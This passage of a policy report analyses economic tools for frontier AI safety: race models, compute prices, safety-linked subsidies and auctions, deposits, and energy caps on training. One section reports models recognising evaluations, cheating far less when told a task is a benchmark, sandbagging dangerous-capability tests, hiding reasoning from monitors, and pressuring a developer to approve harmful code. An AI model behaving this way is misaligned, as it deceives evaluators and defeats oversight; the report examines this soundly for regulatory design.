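An earlier model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), compares punishment with reward in a repeated race between pairs of developers. A safe developer incurs a cost in each round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, v, but has a probability P of losing everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy strategies that have worked well for others.

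If the prize is large, the other payoffs hardly matter. When both developers are safe, each expects half the prize. When both are unsafe, they reach it v times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − P. They do better when both are safe if v(1 − P) is less than 1. With v = 1.5, P must be above 33%.

But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize. On average across safe and unsafe rivals, an unsafe developer does better than a safe one unless 3v(1 − P) is less than 1. With v = 1.5, that means P must be above 78%. When P is between 33% and 78%, developers would do better if they were all safe, but most end up unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

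Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers. In the dilemma zone this usually works at least as well as rewards, and it can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. But efficient punishment also discourages risky development when P is below 33%, which the researchers regard as over-regulation.

Rewards don't have that drawback. A safe developer again slows itself down, this time to speed up a safe rival, which helps only if the rival gains more speed than the helper loses. If the helper loses 1.5 units of speed and the rival gains 3, developers who give rewards do better than unsafe ones when P is above 44% instead of 78%. But safe developers who accept help without giving any do better still, so few developers keep giving it. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody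 knows how large the risk is, and that penalties are stronger when the risk is clearly high.

That advice doesn't transfer directly to frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues describe the paper as a study of government taxes and subsidies, but it models developers helping or hindering each other. A government wouldn't face the same temptation to let others pay for the rewards. More importantly, the disaster in this game hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the model can treat a 30% chance of disaster as acceptable if it brings enough speed. If the disaster killed people outside the industry, the region that Han and colleagues call over-regulation would shrink or disappear. Rewards also make safe developers faster, which is unhelpful if the aim is a slowdown.

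*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a later paper by the same group, models pairs of developers who can promise each other to act safely, with punishment for those who break the promise. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without discouraging development where the risk is low.

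### The number of rivals

In newer models, the answer depends on how many companies are racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. With more companies, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Past a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they had taken part.

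Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also raise the risk of catastrophe once it arrives if the number of companies is above that critical number, but can lower the risk if there are fewer, because companies then have room to invest in both safety and speed. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain.

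This differs from the result of Jensen and colleagues, in which the dividing line for identical developers depends on how safety and performance respond to compute. Each result can hold under its own assumptions. Together they suggest that a regulator would need to know both how safety and performance respond to compute and how intense the competition is. Neither paper measures either for today's frontier developers.

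In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds timing to the analysis of the race. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so delay can reduce risk. A developer that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of leading the market, but counts only its share of the added danger. In the three-developer example, each developer will accept a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. Most of the difference comes from competition for the lead.

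| Developers | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |

Gan chose the inputs so that three developers would spend 50% and face a 75% risk, which makes the table an illustration of a mechanism rather than a forecast. But it shows how expensive compute might improve safety in a way that Jensen and colleagues exclude. If the price drove out one of three developers, the other two would have much less reason to hurry. The gain would come from weaker competition, so a government that wanted it would have to accept a more concentrated industry.

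Developers in the model also partly offset safety measures, as they do in the price example above. If a rule raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, developers feel safer and raise their capabilities research from 50% to 75% of compute, taking the extra compute from customers. The risk falls only to 53.6%. If safety research instead became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66%. The model probably overstates these reactions, because its developers lose nothing by serving fewer customers. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that cheaper safety leads to an equal fall in risk.

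### When rivals can slow down together

In some recent models, developers can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If their capabilities get ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety makes pausing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. Hidden capabilities make pausing harder, since a company can build a lead before its rival notices.

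*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes that stopping is permanent. A company continues as long as another step raises its profits proportionally faster than it raises the risk of disaster. If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out only after a long delay, they may race until disaster strikes.

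Neither model includes a price for compute. A charge on each further step would presumably make that step less profitable, so companies would stop sooner. But if companies would stop only when sure that their rivals had stopped too, better information about rivals might be more effective than a higher price. Some other models can't be used to answer the question because they take safety progress as given. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, whatever they spend.

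Competition can also make companies too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies deciding whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A strong first-mover advantage can lead both to release too early. But when their technologies are similar and testing reveals little, each may wait to learn from the other's release. Changing the price of training compute wouldn't directly address either problem.

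### What evidence is there about θ?

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. They think a substantial conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, but such a conflict isn't enough to justify a higher price for compute. A θ of 0.5 is a real conflict, and more expensive compute still made things worse in the example above.

The cited evidence is mostly about α and β. Askell and colleagues (2021) found that some measures of safety improve with compute roughly as the model assumes. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger. If α and β are about equal, the dividing line is θ = 1, and the answer depends on whether doubling an AI model's performance, with no extra safety work, would more than halve the odds of avoiding disaster.

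In principle, a researcher could measure θ by giving models of different ability the same amount of safety training and recording how often each one fails. Suppose performance doubled on some agreed scale and the odds of passing a demanding safety test fell from 20:1 to 7:1. Then θ would be log(20/7)/log 2, or about 1.5. The result would depend heavily on the scale and the test. Researchers also cannot observe catastrophes repeatedly, so the tests would have to stand in for behaviour that nobody has seen.

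θ may also not have a single value. It could be low for errors that cost customers money, because the market rewards safe products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one, and competition among those companies generally increases spending on safety. That incentive is much weaker for catastrophes, which mainly harm other people. θ might also rise as models become harder to understand or monitor, in which case cheap compute could improve safety at first and reduce it later. OpenAI's figure of 20% more compute for monitoring covers one safeguard at one time, but θ depends on how the compute needed for safeguards grows with capability.

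A regulator would need to know much less about θ if it could charge different prices for safety and performance work. Doubling only safety compute multiplies the odds by 2^α, which is about 1.41 in the example, whatever θ is. Odds of 4 to 1 would become about 5.7 to 1, or 85%, a larger gain than from halving all compute. But a developer could buy compute at the safety price and use it for performance. Auditors enforcing a minimum share for safety would face the same problem.

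Another possibility is to tax all compute and spend the money on safety research that every developer can use. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, should fund such research. In the model, this research would raise A for everyone. If θ is 0.5 and the tax makes developers halve their compute, the research would have to make safety work about 19% more productive just to return the odds to 4 to 1.

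## How could a subsidy be tied to demonstrated safety?

A government could pay a subsidy only to developers that show their models are safe, instead of making compute cheaper for every developer. It would then have to decide what counts as demonstrating safety.

### What governments could give and ask for

The simplest reward is cash or a tax credit. A government could also offer discounted time on a public supercomputer, or require fewer permits from safer developers, as risk multipliers would. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) suggests faster approval, which the US drug regulator already gives to some important medicines. That reward only works where developers need approval, and it doesn't suit a government that wants a slowdown, because it brings models to market sooner.

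Bornstein and Bedi describe another proposal, in which companies that earn a safety certificate from a private body get protection from lawsuits over misuse of their products. This costs the government little, but a certified company has less reason to be careful.

A government could tie a subsidy to a developer's effort, procedures or results. One procedure is writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

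| What the government pays for | Example of a condition | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Spend a set share of compute on published safety research | Compute logs and publications | The research may achieve little |
| Procedures | Meet a security standard or submit a safety case | Inspections and expert review | A company can follow every step and still build a dangerous model |
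| Results | Pass safety tests, or cause no serious incident for three years | Evaluations and incident reports | Tests can mislead, and disasters are too rare to measure |

Any of these payments can go to companies that would have met the condition anyway. Suppose a security standard costs $40 million to meet, and the government pays $50 million to every developer that meets it. If two of three developers already meet it, the government spends $150 million to change the behaviour of one. A tougher standard would waste less money, as would paying only for improvements, but paying only for improvements would give nothing to developers that were careful from the start.

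### An auction that rewards the safer model

Bornstein and colleagues designed a scheme that rewards developers for safer models. The law bars developers from releasing any model below a safety threshold. Developers submit their models by a deadline, and the regulator tests them and rejects those that fall short. It then pairs the remaining models at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but the one with the safer model also wins a premium, such as a tax credit.

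A developer's bid is the amount it has spent on making its model safe. Losing bidders can't recover what they spent on training and testing, whereas losing bidders in the permit auctions described earlier pay nothing. Economists call an auction where losers also pay an all-pay auction.

With only a threshold, a developer spends just enough to pass, because extra safety earns it nothing. The premium changes this, since a developer that spends a little more has a better chance of beating its rival. Let p be the cost of reaching the threshold and v the value of the premium to a particular developer. Let F(z) be the share of rivals to whom the premium is worth less than z. In equilibrium, each developer spends

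b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀^v F(z) dz.

Developers that value the premium more also spend more, so F(v) is the developer's chance of winning. The term vF(v) is its expected winnings, and the integral is the part it keeps as profit. The developer spends the rest on safety beyond the threshold.

For example, suppose the threshold costs $200 million to reach, and the premium's value to each developer is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. A developer that values it at $60 million beats 60% of rivals, so its expected winnings are $36 million. The integral is $18 million, so the developer spends the other $18 million on top of the threshold, for a total of $218 million, and expects to gain $18 million from the premium. Spending $5.5 million less would lower its chance of winning to 50%, and spending $6.5 million more would raise it to 70%, but either change would reduce its expected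 gain to $17.5 million.

Every participating developer has a reason to exceed the threshold, including those that lose. In this example, the two developers in a pair together spend an average of about $33 million more than the threshold requires, which is about half of what the premium is worth to the average winner.

Random pairing can be unfair. If the two safest models are paired, one developer gets no premium, while the developer of a less safe model may win one in another pair. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the pairing many times and paying each developer according to how often it wins. Alternatively, the regulator could rank all the models and pay each developer a share of the premium based on its rank, with the developer of the median model getting half. With so few frontier developers, either method would be much fairer than a single draw.

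### Where the 20% and 15% gains come from

Bornstein and colleagues tested the formula on simulated developers. They gave each developer a total value between 0 and 1, drawn from either a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. A random share, up to half of that total, came from the premium, and the rest came from releasing the model. In 100,000 simulated contests, a developer that spent more or less than the formula recommended did worse.

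They then used the formulas to compare the auction with a simple threshold, and report that the auction raises spending on safety by about 20% and participation by about 15%. These figures come from equations and assumed values, and no real developer took part.

The gains vary with the cost of the threshold. If every total value is equally likely and the threshold costs 0.5, the formulas give average spending of about 0.56, 12% more than the threshold requires. The share of developers taking part rises from 31% to about 39%.

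The gains also depend on a very large premium, averaging a quarter of a developer's total value. If releasing a model is worth $3 billion to its developer, the premium would have to be worth another $1 billion. One of the paper's examples is a $10,000 tax credit, which would produce at most $10,000 of extra safety work per model, because no developer would spend more on winning the premium than it is worth.

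The comparison also leaves out what the premiums cost the government. In the example above, the regulator could spend the same amount by giving half a premium to every developer that meets the threshold. The developer that values the premium at $60 million would then gain $30 million instead of $18 million. More developers would take part than under the auction, but none would have a reason to exceed the threshold, so the case for the auction depends on the extra safety work it encourages.

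The premium's effect also depends on the type of reward. The formula assumes that the premium is worth different amounts to different developers. That is plausible for cheap compute or faster approval, but $60 million in cash is worth about the same to everyone. Standard auction theory predicts that each of the two rivals would then pick its extra spending at random between zero and $60 million, so that nobody could reliably outbid it by a small amount. Together they would spend $60 million on average, so neither would expect to profit from the premium, and it wouldn't attract more developers.

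Higher participation isn't always good for safety. A developer that stays out can't release its model, so higher participation puts more models on the market. The scheme also controls only release, so a developer can still use a failed model internally to help build the next one.

### Can one score measure safety?

The scheme needs a way to rank models by safety. Bornstein and colleagues would combine several measures into one score. Their example is the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which averages experts' grades on subjects ranging from privacy to preparation for extreme risks.

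An average can hide a serious weakness. If the threshold is 65, a developer that scores 95 for privacy and 45 for preventing help with weapons averages 70 and passes. The regulator could fix this by setting a separate minimum for each serious danger and using the combined score only to award the premium. Awarding the premium wouldn't require very precise scores, because broad grades such as low, medium and high are enough to rank most models.

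Bornstein and colleagues also assume that a safer model always costs more. To test this, they trained image classifiers to identify people's gender, using data in which a racial minority made up between 5% and 50% of the examples. They treated collecting more minority data as the cost. A measure of unfairness between racial groups fell with each increase in the minority share, from 22.55 to 9.38. This is decent evidence about fairness in small image models, but very weak evidence about the cost of preventing a frontier model from helping with a cyberattack.

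The proof also assumes that the same spending buys every developer the same safety. But one company may have better researchers, and another may spend heavily on a method that doesn't work. The formula would then predict spending badly. This is still the least worrying of the assumptions, because the regulator can reward the safer model whatever it cost.

A third assumption is that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. A developer can then predict its official score, but it may also be able to raise that score by training on likely test questions, without making the model much safer in other situations. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that developers could share their test data with the regulator if the two sets differ. Sharing would make the tests more alike but also easier to prepare for.

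### Models that recognise tests

Even a secret test may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

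*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of episodes in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers' models went from almost no test awareness to near the level of US models within months.

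Test awareness doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, so these figures alone don't show that its scores are wrong. More worryingly, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to link test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema notes that Anthropic published little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

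*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious way to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced its predecessor's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result fits with a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in which Hobbhahn (2025), the head of a company that tests AI models, reported that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

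With a gap like this, the premium could go to the wrong developer. Suppose one model misbehaves in 34% of ordinary tasks but only 7% of tests, while a rival misbehaves in 20% of both. The first model's developer would win the premium, although customers would see its model misbehave more often. The developer could cause this unintentionally, since keeping whichever training methods raise the score may produce a model that is good at recognising tests.

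The regulator can't correct for this by deducting a fixed amount from every score, because the error can go either way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests at OpenAI and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved scores substantially in opposite directions. If every score were wrong by the same amount, the regulator might set the threshold in the wrong place but could still rank models correctly. When the error differs between models, the ranking becomes unreliable too.

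Paying developers according to test scores raises a further problem when the tests measure dangerous abilities, because a low score looks safe. Models sometimes deliberately underperform on such tests, so the subsidy could reward a developer whose model has dangerous abilities that the test missed.

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal some of this, but it is becoming less dependable. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six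 minutes.

Evaluators and developers may also interpret the same results differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A regulator would have to settle that question before deciding whether to pay Anthropic for it.

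Test scores are still useful as warnings, since a model that misbehaves even when it recognises a test probably deserves attention, but they are a poor basis for large payments. Apollo Research (2026) expects test awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding it. For now, a government would do better to pay for things a model can't fake, such as protecting its files from theft or giving outside evaluators access to its internal workings. O'Brien argues that such access could help evaluators neutralise a model's awareness of a test.

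### Deposits returned if nothing goes wrong

A government could also hold a deposit that the developer gets back only if nothing goes wrong once the model is in real use. The payment then depends on actual harm, so a model that behaves well only in tests doesn't help its developer.

The idea comes from bottle deposits. Bornstein and Bedi note that a year after Michigan introduced such a scheme, people were returning 95% of bottles. A shop can see at once that a customer has brought back a bottle, whereas a regulator has to decide whether an AI model caused a particular harm and whether anyone has concealed other harms. Bornstein and Bedi also propose an environmental deposit. Developers would pay it before training, in proportion to the energy they expect to use, and get part of it back if the model proved efficient. This is closer to a bottle deposit, because reading an electricity meter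 can settle most disputes.

A safety deposit works best against fairly common incidents. Suppose a $20 million safeguard cuts the chance of a serious data theft within three years from 20% to 5%. If the developer would lose a $150 million deposit after such a theft, the safeguard saves it an average of $22.5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

Very rare disasters would require an impossibly large deposit. The $1 billion safeguard in the example near the start of the report would be worth buying only if the deposit exceeded $600 billion, which is more than the developer is worth. Deposits, like liability after the event, are therefore limited by what the developer can pay.

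A deposit costs even a careful developer money. If the developer could have earned 10% a year on the money and the government pays 4% interest, a $150 million deposit costs it $9 million a year. A developer close to getting its deposit back would also have a strong reason to hide an incident, so the government could offer part of any forfeited deposit to employees who report one.

### What existing programmes require

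AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders. It offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, and in some cases cloud computing, for work on keeping AI systems under human control. Recipients have to propose useful safety research, but they don't have to show that any particular model is safe. The US government's pilot of public research computing similarly favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI in its first call for projects.

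Chinese cities subsidise companies more directly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* reports that Shenzhen, Shanghai, Chengdu and several other cities have programmes similar to Beijing's, which provides 100 million yuan a year. It describes them as a way to lower the cost of building better AI products, and mentions no safety conditions. Under China's national rules, many public AI services must pass a security assessment to operate, whether or not the company receives a subsidy. No major compute programme appears to tie its payments to how safe the recipient's models prove to be.

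The same paper models whether compute subsidies benefit consumers. In its scenario, one company owns a large AI model, and two competing firms pay to fine-tune it (train it further) on their own specialised data. A typical product is a law firm's AI assistant. The paper measures the benefit to consumers as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay.

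In the model, compute subsidies help consumers only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When those costs are high, policies that strengthen price competition between the two firms work better. Policies that encourage the firms to compete on quality help consumers at any cost level, but they reduce the firms' profits.

As chips get cheaper, subsidies that once failed to help consumers may start to work. The model doesn't cover catastrophic risk, and it deals with fine-tuning rather than frontier training, so it can't justify subsidising frontier developers. But it suggests that governments may have growing economic reasons to pay for compute. In some cases subsidies also raise the profits of both the model's owner and the firms that use it, which would give companies a reason to accept conditions. A city that already plans to spend 100 million yuan on subsidies could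 require recipients to meet a security standard for little more than the cost of inspections.

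## What would a cap on energy per training run do?

Unlike a safety-linked subsidy, an energy cap wouldn't require anyone to judge how safe a model is. But a fixed energy cap would loosen faster than a fixed limit on FLOP, because chips become more efficient every year and developers could do more computation with the same energy. Algorithms also become more efficient every year, which would loosen both limits.

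### Energy and power

An energy cap limits the total electricity a training run uses, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or gigawatt-hours (GWh), while a power cap limits how much electricity a site draws at any moment, in megawatts (MW). A data centre that draws 150 MW for 29 days uses about 104 GWh, and one that draws 50 MW for 87 days uses the same amount. An energy cap of 100 GWh would forbid both runs, but a power cap of 100 MW would forbid only the first, and the developer could still train the same model by drawing less power for longer.

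Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal for capping the energy of each training run to make AI safer. The nearest idea comes from European environmental law. A regulator would sort AI systems by their benefit to society and cap the energy for training and running a system in each class, so medical diagnosis would get a larger allowance than entertainment. For a general-purpose model, which has many uses, the regulator might attribute a fixed fraction of the model's energy, such as a thousandth, to each use. This scheme ranks systems by usefulness, but a very useful model can also be very dangerous. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) note in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* that the UN's Global Digital Compact and Pact for the Future contain no energy caps specific to AI.

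Power caps are ordinary by comparison, since grid operators agree a maximum load with large customers to keep the grid stable. The case for using them for AI safety is that a data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts needs land, substations and permits, and is hard to hide or move. A government could therefore set conditions before the site opens and anyone trains a dangerous model there. The case for controlling chips is stronger, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while almost anybody with enough money can generate electricity.

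### From gigawatt-hours to FLOP

To set an energy cap, a regulator has to know how much training a gigawatt-hour can power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt, or about 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated 700 watts. Real training runs achieve only 30 to 40% of the maximum, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper the American electricity research institute wrote with Epoch AI. The rest of the server, including its cooling and networking, roughly doubles the power per chip to 1.4 kilowatts.

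At 40% of its maximum, one chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run uses 97 GWh, about as much as 9,500 American homes use in a year.

The 1.4 kilowatt figure excludes the building's cooling and electrical losses. xAI's data centre in Memphis had a peak capacity of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.5 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates from designs for newer Nvidia systems that a whole site draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips, which would mean 1.7 kilowatts per H100.

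| Power per chip | Energy for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | At 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kW | 97 GWh | 130 GWh |
| 1.5 kW | 104 GWh | 139 GWh |
| 1.7 kW | 118 GWh | 157 GWh |

So training with 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes roughly 100 GWh, but a badly run site could use 60% more electricity for the same training on the same chips. At the 100 GWh rate, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have used roughly 500 GWh.

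Chips newer than the H100, which began shipping in late 2022, do more computation per watt, so a fixed energy cap would allow more computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves by 40% a year. At that rate, if a 100 GWh cap allowed 10^26 FLOP at the start, it would allow about 2.7 times as much (1.4^3) after three years. That estimate is based on only nine widely used chips. A set of 47 chips gives 26% a year, which would double the allowance over the same period. EPRI's high assumption is 52% a year, which includes a switch to less precise arithmetic and would increase the allowance 3.5-fold.

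A rough check using records for the largest data centre gives a figure close to the 40% estimate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Together, these rates imply that compute per watt has grown about 43% a year.

At that rate, a regulator would have to cut the energy cap by about 29% a year to keep the permitted compute constant, and much faster to keep capability constant. If better algorithms also made each FLOP six times as useful every year (the middle estimate used earlier for a compute cap), a fixed energy cap would allow the equivalent of about 590 times today's training after three years, compared with 216 times under a fixed compute cap.

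### How fast training power is growing

A fixed energy cap would still restrict developers, because they have been increasing compute much faster than chips have improved. EPRI breaks the growth in power into three parts. If compute grows 4-fold a year, runs last 26% longer each year and chips become 40% more efficient, the power that the largest run needs grows by

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 times a year.

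Training for longer reduces the power a developer needs but not the energy. Compute per run grows 4-fold a year and energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold, so energy per run grows about 2.9-fold a year. Under a fixed energy cap, compute per run could grow only as fast as efficiency, which is about 2.7-fold in three years instead of 64-fold.

In August 2025, when the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). A 100-day run at 4 GW would use 9,600 GWh, nearly a hundred times the 100 GWh in the example. The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing 4- to 5-fold a year and doesn't model whether anyone can supply that much power.

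Newer figures broadly fit it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide that Epoch AI updated in July, projects that a frontier training run will need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the largest site's power was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Anthropic had predicted much faster growth, with a single model needing 5 GW by 2027, according to Tanner and colleagues. EPRI expected only 1 to 2 GW by 2028. Anthropic made its forecast while arguing that the US energy system wasn't ready for AI's needs, so the company had an interest in a high number.

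### What an energy cap rewards

Under an energy cap, a developer can train a larger model by using electricity more efficiently. It could replace its H100s with Nvidia's B200s, which are about 62% more efficient, and do its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the FLOP per watt. It could also raise utilisation from 30% to 40% and cut the building's energy overhead from 30% to 10%. Together these changes would allow about five times as much training for the same electricity, although the gain from 8-bit numbers may be smaller in practice.

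These are all worth encouraging if the aim is to save electricity. At the average emissions of US power that Bornstein and Bedi use, 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a 100 GWh run causes about 37,000 tonnes of emissions. A developer that trains the same model with half the electricity avoids half of those emissions. But if it uses the efficiency to train a stronger model within the cap, emissions stay the same and the model may be more dangerous. Under the same cap, a developer with newer chips could also train a much larger model than one with older chips, whatever its safeguards.

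One advantage of an energy cap over a FLOP limit is that it needs no rule for whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, because it counts the electricity that either uses. Under a FLOP limit, developers would dispute that rule because it would change how large a model they could train.

The climate benefit of a cap on each run would probably be small. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and a 150 MW run uses 0.5% of that. If a cap ended the run early, the developer would probably use its chips for experiments or customers rather than leave them idle. The cap would also apply equally to runs powered by solar and by gas.

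A cap on energy per training run might even increase total electricity use, by encouraging developers to train smaller models and let them compute for longer when answering. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, use on average 30 times as much energy as models without that ability. Similarly, across the industry, the power needed for each AI task is falling rapidly, but the International Energy Agency still expects data centres' total consumption to double by 2030 (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). A government mainly worried about the climate would do better to limit or price the emissions of all data centres than to cap individual runs.

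### Which energy would count?

A utility's meter measures a whole site's electricity use. That is enough to check a cap on the site but not a cap on each training run, because the site may be training one model, testing others and serving customers at the same time. For a cap on each run, the operator would have to divide the electricity between jobs, which it could do from its logs of which chips worked on each job and for how long. But an auditor could use the same logs to calculate FLOP directly, so a cap on each run would lose most of its advantage over a compute quota.

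The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the building's overhead. Counting all the electricity the site uses would give developers a reason to improve their cooling, which would help the environment. For safety, the electricity that reaches the chips is a better measure because it tracks the amount of computing more closely. With Epoch AI's overhead factor, only about 41 GWh of every 100 GWh used at the site reaches the chips.

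It is harder to decide whether the cap should count experiments and failed runs. Ebert and colleagues report that final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%. A cap on only the final run would therefore miss most of the electricity used to develop a new model, and developers could shift more work into runs labeled as experiments. Counting every run would prevent this, but a developer that stopped a run halfway because of a safety problem would lose the allowance it had already used, which would give it a reason to continue. The regulator could restore that allowance if the developer deleted the unfinished model.

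Generating synthetic data, which an existing model writes to train a new one, also uses energy before the run begins. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to handle 750 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, producing 10 trillion tokens of training data would take about 10^25 FLOP, or 10 GWh on the H100s in the example. That is a tenth of a 100 GWh cap, and a developer could avoid counting it by classifying it as ordinary use of the older model.

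Later training creates a similar loophole. A developer could stop at 99 GWh, save the model, and resume the next week under the name of a new run. The cap could instead apply to all the energy that went into a model and the models it came from, but then a model that had reached the limit could never receive another update, even one that corrected a safety flaw. A small extra allowance for such corrections would help, but someone would have to decide which updates qualified, as with a minimum share of compute for safety research.

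### Several sites and private power plants

A power cap on each site may not limit the size of a run, because developers can connect sites. EPRI notes that companies have already synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. In October 2025 Epoch AI illustrated how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would need about 830 MW each on average, so a cap of 1 GW per site wouldn't prevent the run. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they rely on this method, which suggests that a single large site is still easier. A per-site cap would give them a reason to split their runs sooner.

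A cap on energy per training run would count the electricity used at all sites, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting the run between them. But if the sites were in different states or countries, a single regulator might not be able to see all the records. A compromise would be to limit each company's combined power use across its sites. This would not require accounting for individual runs, but it would also restrict service to customers.

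Private generation is a problem for any rule that relies on grid connections. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have turned to power plants on their own sites, typically burning natural gas, because they couldn't connect to the grid quickly enough. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. A utility's meter wouldn't record that electricity, so the law would have to require meters on every source that feeds the site.

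A cap on grid power alone could therefore leave training unchanged and harm the environment. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis after xAI installed its turbines. Private power plants would also make it harder for a government to stop a dangerous training run by cutting off its grid power.

### Rules that already ration power

Governments and utilities already decide which data centres can get power, and on what terms, to protect the grid, the climate or other customers. Some of their methods could also serve AI safety.

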